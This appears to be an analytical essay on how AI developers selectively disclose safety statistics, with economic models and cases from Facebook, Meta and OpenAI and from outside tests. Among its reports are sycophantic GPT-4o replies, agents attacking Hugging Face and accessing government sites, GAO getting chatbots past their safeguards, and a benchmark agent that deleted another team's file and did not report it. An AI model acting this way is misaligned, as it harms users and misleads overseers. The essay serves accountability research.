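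Suppose 200 companies have failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 10%, but only 100 of them have measured theirs. A measured company stays silent if its rate is above what readers assume about silent companies. The silent group consists of these companies and the 100 unmeasured ones, whose rates average 5%. The cutoff c must therefore equal the average rate of the silent group, which gives c² − 40c + 200 = 0 and a cutoff of about 5.9%. About 59 of the measured companies publish. The other 41 stay silent, and their rates average 7.9%. Averaging those 41 with the 100 unmeasured companies gives 5.9% again, so what readers assume about silent companies is correct on average.

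By staying silent, a company that knows its failure rate is 9% can now lead readers to take it for one at 5.9%. Unraveling has stopped with 71% of all companies silent. Only 29% of the silent companies are hiding something, so readers can't fairly accuse any one of them of doing so.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also conclude that only some of the companies with information will disclose it when investors cannot tell whether a silent company has no information or is withholding bad news. The share that discloses depends on how many companies investors believe have the information.

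| Companies that have measured | Failure rate readers assume from silence | Measured companies that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | almost none |

Even if 99% of companies have measured their rates, those with rates above 9.1% can still stay silent and be mistaken for the 1% that have not.

Some AI developers, such as IBM and Writer, say they lack the data. OpenAI could not plausibly say the same about its mental-health figures after October 2025, when it showed that it could estimate them, so readers have more reason to be suspicious when its later updates leave them out. A company can easily remove much of the doubt by stating truthfully which behaviors it measures, even if it keeps the results private.

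### False and incomparable figures

Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth because buyers can easily check their claims, for example by weighing a diamond. This assumption does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can easily verify what "best" means. Deployment statistics are closer to the doctor's claim, since outsiders don't have the logs needed to check them.

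Dishonest companies make honest ones harder to believe. Suppose every company has measured its failure rate, but a fifth of them will publish whatever figure makes them look best. The liars would spread their claims over the low figures so that no single figure looked suspicious. At a published rate of 1%, there would be about 11 liars for every 10 honest companies, and the average true failure rate of the two groups combined would be 3.1%. That average would be the same at every published figure below 3.1%, so an honest company with a rate of 0.5% could not convince readers that its rate was any lower than 3.1%.

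Unraveling also requires figures that readers can rank. In the earlier example, where 2% of users were in crisis, a competitor with three times as many crises could report crises in 0.45% of messages and appear safer. If each company can choose its own denominator, a company with bad results can publish a true figure that looks good instead of staying silent.

### How sceptical people are

Even with truthful, comparable figures, unraveling depends on readers drawing the right conclusion when a company publishes nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

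The senders' expectations may be the more worrying finding for readers of company statistics. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the more lenient they expected receivers to be, the more they withheld. A company with a communications department and years of press coverage to study should be at least as good at predicting how the public will react to a missing figure.

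Moderate credulity among readers is enough to stop unraveling. In the earlier example, companies have rates from 0 to 10%. Assume that they have all measured their rates and everyone knows it. If readers start from the 5% average and adjust only halfway toward the true average of the silent companies, they end up assuming that a silent company's rate is 6.7%. The third of companies with rates above 6.7% stay silent, and their true average is 8.3%.

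Feedback corrected this in the laboratory, but readers of AI statistics get very little feedback. They seldom learn an unpublished rate unless a leak or lawsuit reveals internal documents.

Food labels offer a test outside the laboratory. The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels, previously voluntary, compulsory on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressings using label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not, roughly as Dye's theory predicts. After the law, sales of high-fat dressings fell by roughly 5%, so some shoppers evidently learned something from the labels that they had not inferred from their absence.

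This is weaker evidence of credulity than the experiment. An unlabelled dressing could have been moderately or extremely fatty, so even a fully sceptical shopper would have underestimated the fat in the fattest ones until the labels distinguished them. Tastes may also have changed over those years. Salad dressing is also an easy case for disclosure, because all the labels use the same format and anyone can send a bottle to a laboratory. If voluntary labelling left gaps there, voluntary publication will probably leave larger ones in deployment statistics.

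### The best of ten metrics

A company that publishes some results can still choose which ones. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few of many facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A sceptical buyer then assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favorable fact reported. If a developer announces improvements of 30, 20 and 12 points, a sceptical reader would conclude that no other metric improved by more than 12 points and that some may have got worse.

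Selection can even make a model look improved when it isn't. Suppose a company tracks ten independent metrics and its new model is no better or worse than the old one on any of them. Each measured change is then pure noise, which follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the ten changes cancel out, but the best one is an improvement of about 15 points and the best three have a mean of about 11. In roughly four cases out of five, at least one metric shows an improvement of 10 points or more.

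The effect grows with the number of metrics the company tracks. The best of three shows an average gain of about 8 points, and the best of 20 about 19. The best of ten would have to show a gain of about 26 points for chance alone to produce it less than 5% of the time, compared with about 16 points for a single metric chosen in advance. So the number of metrics matters nearly as much as the result, but companies rarely publish that number.

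Real metrics are correlated, which weakens the effect. If every pair of the ten had a correlation of 0.5, the best one would show a gain of about 11 points instead of 15. Random sampling error is also small when a company grades a million conversations, but changing the grader, definition or comparison date can move a figure far more than sampling error does.

Companies can also publish selectively when the changes are real, such as when a model improves on five metrics and gets worse on five others. Measuring the same metrics again helps distinguish real gains from noise, because gains that came from noise will usually shrink or vanish. But repeating only the published metrics will not reveal the five that got worse.

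OpenAI has not always picked the most flattering result. Its October 2025 headline used the production figures rather than the larger gains on its automated tests, and its GPT-5.6 forecast included a change for the worse. But readers can't tell from either publication whether OpenAI left out other metrics it tracked.

### Committing to a list in advance

A company could prevent much of this by publishing a fixed list of metrics before it has the results. The list would need to give each metric's denominator, grader, baseline and publication date, since a company that fixes only the names can still choose among versions of each metric. In the example of ten metrics, the average reported gain would then fall from 15 points to zero, the correct figure.

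A list also addresses Dye's problem, because it tells readers what the company measures. If a promised figure doesn't appear, they no longer have to wonder whether it exists and can return to extreme scepticism. Because the company knows this, it has a reason to publish bad results.

Companies might want this themselves. When half of them have measured, readers assume 5.9% for every silent company, including the unmeasured ones, whose true average is 5%. Companies hiding bad results benefit because readers can't distinguish them from unmeasured companies, which look worse as a result. A developer that expects its product to be good but has not yet measured it would therefore do better to commit in advance to publishing the result, if readers believe the commitment.

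A list of metrics does not make the figures accurate, and it does not fix a grader that misses half the cases. A company can also be selective before it publishes the list, for example by privately measuring 30 behaviors and listing only the ten it expects to improve. To prevent this, outsiders such as clinicians or consumer groups would have to help choose the metrics.

A fixed list of metrics can also distort a company's work. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), a paper in *The Accounting Review*, cites an earlier result by Holmstrom and Milgrom that managers put too many resources into whatever most affects the measures others can see. It finds a similar distortion even when managers may choose whether to disclose the measure. AI developers can target a metric unusually directly by training a model on it, as OpenAI did when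 it used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5. If the list covers flattery but not emotional dependence, flattery may fall while dependence gets worse. Keeping a few metrics undisclosed until the results come out would reduce this problem, but outsiders would then need another way to know that the company had not picked those metrics after seeing the results.

### Whether criticism discourages publishing

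People who work on transparency inside companies often worry that companies will stop publishing if critics attack every imperfect figure. The theory partly supports this worry, because unraveling assumes that publishing is free, and Grossman warns that the result fails when it isn't.

Suppose that publishing hurts a company as much as a failure rate one point higher would, because of headlines, lawsuits and staff time. Companies with rates above 8% then stay silent, and readers assume their rate is 9%. If the harm rises to three points, every company above 4% stays silent. At five points, no company publishes. Dye defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could change a company's future earnings, and a crisis rate that a plaintiff's lawyer can quote in court surely qualifies.

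Publishing unflattering statistics can bring a company bad press. OpenAI's October 2025 post led to headlines about suicidal users, while competitors that published no comparable estimate gave journalists no figure to report. OpenAI's later silence on prevalence may have had causes other than this coverage.

But criticism does not have to discourage companies from publishing. Even a vague statement, if true, can only rule out possibilities, so the worst case after it is never worse than the worst case after silence. A reader who assumes the worst either way therefore gives a company no reason to stay silent. The harm comes from critics who are harder on a flawed figure than on a missing one. Critics who ask OpenAI for its methods should ask the same of developers that have published nothing.

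A rule that companies must publish everything they measure can also discourage measuring. In the case where half the companies have measured, readers assume a figure of 5.9% for a company without a measurement. A company that measures and can hide bad results can expect readers to assume 4.1% on average, so it benefits from measuring. If it had to publish whatever it found, readers would assume an average of 5% whether it measured or not, and it would have no reason to spend money on measuring. Requiring companies to measure and publish specific things would avoid this.

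Grossman also objects to very broad disclosure laws. Under such laws, buyers can sue over any fact the seller left out when something goes wrong, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts of information, much of it irrelevant. Buyers then have to work through all of it, and the disclosures may become too noisy to reveal which sellers are good. Grossman concludes that buyers are better off without such a law where disclosure costs nothing, but urges "extreme caution" in applying this to cases where disclosure is costly. A short list of precisely defined metrics would avoid most of the irrelevant information.

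## Internal documents and insiders' accounts of selective reporting

The theory predicts that some companies will withhold bad figures, but outsiders can rarely tell which companies do. Occasionally an employee leaks a document or testifies, or a court orders a company to release its records. Outsiders can then compare what the company knew with what it published.

Cases known from leaks and lawsuits are a skewed sample, because people have little reason to leak evidence of full disclosure, and plaintiffs sue when somebody has been hurt. If ten withheld reports have come to light, the total could be 12 or 1,000. A leak can prove that one company withheld something, and sometimes why, but it cannot show how common withholding is.

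### Facebook's shelved report

Selective reporting is best documented at social media companies. In August 2021, Facebook published a report on its most widely viewed posts in the US from April to June. The top posts were mostly harmless things like recipes and cute animals, and Facebook called itself "by far the most transparent platform on the internet".

Two days later, the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March but not released it. Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, a reprint of the Times story, describes internal emails in which executives worried that the report would make the company look bad. The most-viewed link in the unreleased report was a news article whose headline suggested that a coronavirus vaccine had killed a Florida doctor.

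Facebook admitted the next day that it had held the report back, and released it. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" first (Michigan Public, 2021). In a longer statement quoted in Madhyamam's *Fb shelved its report on 'most viewed posts'*, Stone added that Facebook knew how much attention the report would attract, which is close to what the emails show.

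Evidence of selective disclosure is seldom this strong, because outsiders have the withheld report, the emails about it and the company's admission. This evidence does not show that either report was inaccurate, or that vaccine misinformation was widespread on Facebook. The article came from a mainstream newspaper, the South Florida Sun Sentinel, and a ranking shows which link came first but not whether it got 5% of all views or a thousandth of 1%. But anyone who saw only the second report would have assumed that the recipes were typical.

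The August report was the first Facebook published in the series, so outsiders had no reason to suspect an earlier one existed. Dye's theory predicts withholding in this situation. Once a company has started a quarterly series, a missing quarter is much easier to notice.

### Broken rules and bad experiences

Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes prevalence figures for content that breaks its rules, and these are usually small fractions of a percent of all views. An internal survey produced much larger numbers. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, described it to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. The Record reports that Béjar's team surveyed about 238,000 users on their experiences over the previous seven days. Among Instagram users under 16, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in that time.

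The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* also reports that, in that week, 26% of under-16s had a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth felt worse about themselves after viewing other people's posts. Béjar accused Meta of "grading its own homework".

The survey and the published rates can both be accurate, because they measure different things.

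| | Meta's prevalence rate | The internal survey |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A view of content that breaks Meta's rules | A bad experience that a user remembers |
| Denominator | All views | Users who answered |
| Who decides | Meta, applying its rules | The user |

The choice of denominator, views or users, can alone explain a large gap between two figures. Suppose that harassment makes up 0.05% of views and a teenager sees 300 posts a week. If every post is equally likely to be harassing, the chance of seeing at least one harassing post that week is about 14%. For a teenager who sees 1,000 posts, it is 39%. A company can therefore report that harassment makes up 0.05% of views while a large minority of its young users see it each week.

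The definition of a violation widens the gap further. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press quotes Béjar's account of how his daughter, then 16, posted about cars on Instagram and got the reply "Get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her, but Béjar wrote that it was "far from being policy violating", so even a perfect detector of rule-breaking would leave it out. If there were four such hurtful but permitted posts for every one that broke the rules, the chance of seeing at least one hurtful post in 300 would rise from 14% to 53%. A count of views would also miss some harm, such as harm in private messages.

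Meta replied that prevalence figures and user surveys measure different things and that it acts on both. That is correct, but it does not address Béjar's complaint that Meta showed the public the more flattering of the two. In KSL's *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*, Béjar accuses the company of using carefully crafted metrics to downplay harm.

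Béjar's testimony is good evidence that Meta had the survey results and that they were much worse than its public figures suggested. But the survey depends on memory, people who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer, and respondents may differ on what counts as an unwanted advance. It also can't show whether Meta counted rule-breaking posts correctly, a separate question that outside auditors have examined.

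OpenAI's figures on poor responses resemble Meta's prevalence rates because OpenAI wrote the definition of a poor response and its own grader applies it. A reply that follows OpenAI's guidelines counts as good even if the user feels worse afterward. To find such cases, OpenAI would have to ask a random sample of users what had happened to them that week, as Béjar's team did.

### What OpenAI's metrics missed in April 2025

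The most detailed account of an AI developer's internal results before a bad launch is OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the company's first explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed*, a much fuller explanation, on May 2.

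Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's usual tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

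The numbers looked good partly because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in its launch process, although it had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them. The update had also added these same ratings to the training rewards, which OpenAI believes contributed to the sycophancy.

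Even if OpenAI had published every metric it had on April 24, readers would still have gotten the wrong impression. The only warning was in the testers' remarks, which companies do not normally publish.

OpenAI's account is most believable where it embarrasses OpenAI, which had no reason to invent testers whose doubts it overrode. But outsiders can't see the testers' notes, the test scores or the size of the A/B test. OpenAI did not estimate what share of replies were sycophantic during those few days, or how many users acted on bad advice. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and its GPT-5 system card three months later included sycophancy figures.

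### The economists who left OpenAI

In late 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as possible job losses. At least two members of the company's economic research team had left over this, according to the magazine's sources. One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

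OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had argued internally that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. Kwon has a point that a company selling a technology should address its harms as well as study them, but that does not justify publishing less about them.

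Outsiders know much less about this dispute than about Facebook's. They have seen a few words from one message, passed on by unnamed sources, but no withheld study, draft or number. OpenAI might have suppressed a finding, asked for more cautious wording, or declined to start a project. Its answer doesn't settle the matter, because a team can study more subjects and still leave out awkward results.

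Cunningham's resignation is some evidence of selective reporting, since people rarely leave a job at OpenAI without a serious reason. But Cunningham could sincerely believe that the team had become an advocacy group even if its managers thought they were only setting priorities. A public list of the studies the team had begun would help outsiders judge whether it reported selectively.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

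On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the shooter's ChatGPT account since June 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

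OpenAI confirmed the main facts. It said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", The Standard reports. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police earlier, and OpenAI has since said it would report the same activity under its revised criteria.

It is less clear who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026), citing the same Journal report, writes that the group of employees decided. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed in September 2026, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police. But the lawsuit cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).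 Readers may therefore mistake the newspaper report and the lawsuit for two separate sources of the allegation.

Better evidence may soon be available. OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's conversations secret, but on December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered their release on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found no compelling reason for a blanket seal. The public will be able to judge whether the messages suggested a credible plan, but the logs won't show what OpenAI's employees said to each other about them.

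The case also shows how little a count of banned accounts reveals about safety. If OpenAI had published its number of bans for violence that June, this account would have added one to the total and made the company look slightly more vigilant. Mistakenly banning a user for writing a violent short story would have had the same effect. The count wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had warned anyone or whether banned users had come back.

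The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to ChatGPT with a second account after OpenAI banned her. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, said that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had named the shooter. A company can therefore truthfully count a ban as enforcement even though the person is still using its product. The same caution applies to Anthropic's ban count.

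### Counting referrals to the police

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. This figure is closer to what people in Tumbler Ridge would have wanted to know than a ban count is. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, a breakdown by country or type of threat, or the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

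Comparisons with earlier quarters could also mislead, because OpenAI has changed its criteria for referrals. Suppose its investigators see 1,000 worrying users each quarter, of whom 50 meet the old threshold and 200 meet the new one. Referrals would quadruple even if users were no more dangerous and OpenAI's detectors no better at finding them. The company could separate these effects by applying both thresholds to the same quarter's cases.

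OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the stages before a referral. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff review it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI contacts the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, so most bans for violence are known only to OpenAI and the user. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the process stopped at a ban. If OpenAI published how many accounts reached each stage, readers could see how many people it had considered dangerous enough to ban or investigate but not to report, though not how many threats its systems had never flagged.

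To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories. In one, police arrested a Brazilian farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers, after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The case shows that at least one referral led to an arrest, but not how many others were useful or how many sent police to someone who was only venting.

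Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, similarly argues in CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) that the figure of 200 gives little information about how many credible threats OpenAI missed, how many users it wrongly flagged or what happened after the referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular metric.

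A court declaration from April 2026 illustrates a further weakness of counts by category. In *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A G*, an anonymous litigant, Doe (2026), describes a man who came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea with ChatGPT. He then had the chatbot write psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to Doe's friends and colleagues. In August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to an email between him and the company that he copied to Doe.

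The email is good evidence that OpenAI banned the man and of the category it gave the ban, but not of whether he had done anything involving weapons. In a table of bans by category, he would appear as a weapons case, and the harassment Doe describes would not appear. A crisis rate calculated over users would also miss Doe and the victims in Tumbler Ridge, because the people harmed were not the ones using ChatGPT.

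### Incidents that grew after the first disclosure

Other disputes in 2026 concerned OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own. During tests that summer, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that later reports showed the incident to be far larger than the company's first disclosures had suggested. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Late that month, it apologized to Australia and named four agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

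A first account that understates an incident is weaker evidence of withholding than a shelved report, because companies investigate in stages and an honest early count can be wrong. The important question is what the company knew on the day it published. The delay of about three months before OpenAI named the Australian agencies doesn't settle this, because its investigators may have identified them in July or only in September. Dated internal records would help. Casar has asked for some of the missing information, and Congress can press for answers that a member of the public would never get.

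All of these cases at AI developers come from OpenAI, which is also one of the companies most exposed to leaks and lawsuits. Many journalists cover it, and it faces 38 lawsuits in one federal court over the failure to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The cases therefore don't show that OpenAI is the most secretive company, since Anthropic or Google could have withheld just as many unflattering figures without a leak or lawsuit revealing them.

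## Outside tests of the public product

Outsiders can find out how a chatbot behaves without leaked information, because anyone can send it a prompt and read the reply. In an outside test, researchers write a set of prompts, send them to the product and count how many replies fail some standard, for example by giving dangerous instructions or getting a fact wrong.

The count shows how the product responds to those prompts. A company's failure rate in production also depends on how often real users send such prompts:

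rate in use = sum over prompt types of (share of traffic × failure rate on that type)

Suppose a chatbot receives three types of prompt.

| Prompt type | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Contribution to rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Messages from people in distress | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Requests for dangerous help | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| All prompts | 100% | | 0.11% |

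A researcher who sends the chatbot 100 dangerous requests will find that it fails on about 50 of them, yet the company can truthfully report a failure rate of 0.11% across all traffic. An outsider can estimate the failure rate for each type of request by experiment, but not the share of traffic each type makes up.

A test can still expose a contradiction if the company publishes enough figures. Suppose the company also disclosed that 1% of prompts come from people in distress. Its overall failure rate of 0.11% would then mean that the product fails on at most 11% of those prompts. If researchers found failures on 30%, either one of the company's figures would be wrong or the test prompts would be harder than real messages from people in distress.

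### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. In October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test in which GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. CCDH researchers sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 prompts (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

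The gap of 11 replies is suggestive but could be due to chance. If the two sets of 120 replies were independent samples, two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. If both models got the same prompts, statistical significance depends on how many they handled differently. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level if that number were 25 or fewer, but not if it were 40. GPT-4o may have done better by chance, but the result does not support OpenAI's claim of improvement on prompts of this kind.

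Both findings could be right, because OpenAI and CCDH tested different things. In a hypothetical example, sensitive conversations come in two types, people describing their own distress and people asking for harmful material. GPT-5 cuts the failure rate on the first type from 10% to 6%, but the rate on the second rises from 43% to 53%, as CCDH found. If requests for harmful material are 5% of these conversations, the overall failure rate falls from 11.7% to 8.4%, an improvement of 28%. If they are half, the overall rate rises from 26.5% to 29.5%. The overall rate stays the same if they are about 29%, and only OpenAI could find out whether their actual share on ChatGPT is above or below that.

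The 99% in Quinn's headline is how often GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation, which CCDH considers a way of increasing engagement. Offering to continue can be harmful if the next reply would be a more detailed diet plan for someone with anorexia, but a crisis counselor also tries to keep people talking. A reader who took the 99% as the share of dangerous replies would nearly double the real figure.

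### What counts as a refusal

GPT-5 also changed what a refusal rate means. OpenAI had trained earlier models mainly to either comply with a risky request or refuse it. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a new method, introduced with GPT-5, that trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework could be planning a holiday display or building explosives. The new model might explain the general principle and leave out the dangerous details.

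A partial answer like this isn't a refusal, so the refusal rate can fall without the model giving out more dangerous information. The rate can also fall because the model is giving out more of it. CCDH believes the new method stops unsafe replies less effectively than refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). Testing this requires grading the content of the replies, as CCDH did, because counting refusals would make the new method look worse even if it worked perfectly.

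One solution is to report several rates. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested open-source models with antisemitic and dangerous prompts and scored outright refusal, evasion and harmful content separately. A model that changes the subject whenever someone asks it to deny the Holocaust would score zero for both refusal and harmful content, and a reader needs both numbers to understand what it does.

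The opposite problem is a reply that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) manually reviewed ChatGPT's replies to 110 prompts about surveillance, sent through the public website between March and May 2026. Some replies stated a refusal but still gave detailed instructions or working code, with a short ethical caveat. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count these replies as safe.

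ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests in the study, or 60%, and for 40 of the 55 that used known techniques for getting around safeguards. These shares are weak evidence about surveillance requests in general. Hussain kept the techniques that had worked in a pilot, which raises the second figure, and warns that such rates describe only the prompts in the set. Some of the requests could also be ordinary technical work, such as building a facial recognition system for several cameras, so whether answering them is a failure depends on who is asking.

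Refusals are even harder to score for agents, because their tasks have many steps. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 harmful tasks. It refuses 20 immediately, starts 15 but then stops on ethical grounds, gets stuck on 10 because it lacks the skill, and completes 55.

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Refused at the first step | 20% |
| Refused at any point | 35% |
| Did not complete the task, for any reason | 45% |

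A developer could publish any of these figures as a measure of safety. The 45% makes the product look safest but is the least robust, since a more capable model would finish some of the 10 tasks this one couldn't. The 35% also includes tasks where the agent stopped too late, for example after sending the first of several threatening messages.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, used more than one of these methods to test agents that operate phone apps on a user's behalf. The researchers made harmful requests in plain language, without any tricks. In a quick check of 1,381 tasks, they gave each agent the instruction once and recorded whether it refused. They then had five models attempt 50 tasks each on real phones. The models completed 68.8% of the tasks on average, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of 50.

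The study also found that a model's ability to recognize harmful instructions is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse them. One small open-source model correctly identified more than two-thirds of the instructions as harmful when asked, but carried out almost all of the same instructions when given them as tasks. Testing only whether it could recognize harm would have made it look far safer than it was.

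The study's rates also depend on its definition of misuse. Sun and colleagues count a task as misuse if its outcome would break one of six laws and regulations. This definition covers fraud and threats, but about 12% of the cases they started from belong to a category that includes advocating against marriage and flaunting wealth online. An American developer could reasonably let its agent post such things, and the study would count those posts against the developer.

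### Testers who keep trying

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. It randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out such an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

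All four chatbots also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. The four companies would therefore get a perfect score on whether their safeguards ever activated and zero on whether they held. A chatbot that refused 19 messages and answered the twentieth would have a 95% refusal rate even though the user got the plan.

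Four successes in four tests are too few for a precise failure rate, but if these safeguards withstood half of all such efforts, GAO would have had only a one-in-16 chance of getting past all four. The results can't rank the companies, because GAO replaced their names with letters and gave their chatbots different scenarios. They also don't show how much the chatbots would add to what an attacker could do alone. GAO acknowledges the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring that advantage would require a second team working on the same plans with only a search engine.

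For dangers this severe, the failure rate in actual use is a poor measure of safety. Requests to plan a bombing are presumably a tiny share of traffic, so a chatbot could fail on all of them without visibly changing its overall failure rate. An attacker will also try again after a refusal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests run by a security startup, estimates that an attempt to get chemical weapons help past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, somebody who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because OpenAI may close the account after a few of them, or the attacker may learn from each failure.

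### The same test for every company

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026. It tests models from many companies on the same tasks, so readers can compare their scores directly. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

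| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

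The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. If that scenario were database maintenance, a company that used the model only for that would see cheating in a fifth of its tasks. Business customers can correct for this better than the public can, because they know what they use agents for. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so these customers can put their own traffic shares into the formula and estimate their own rate.

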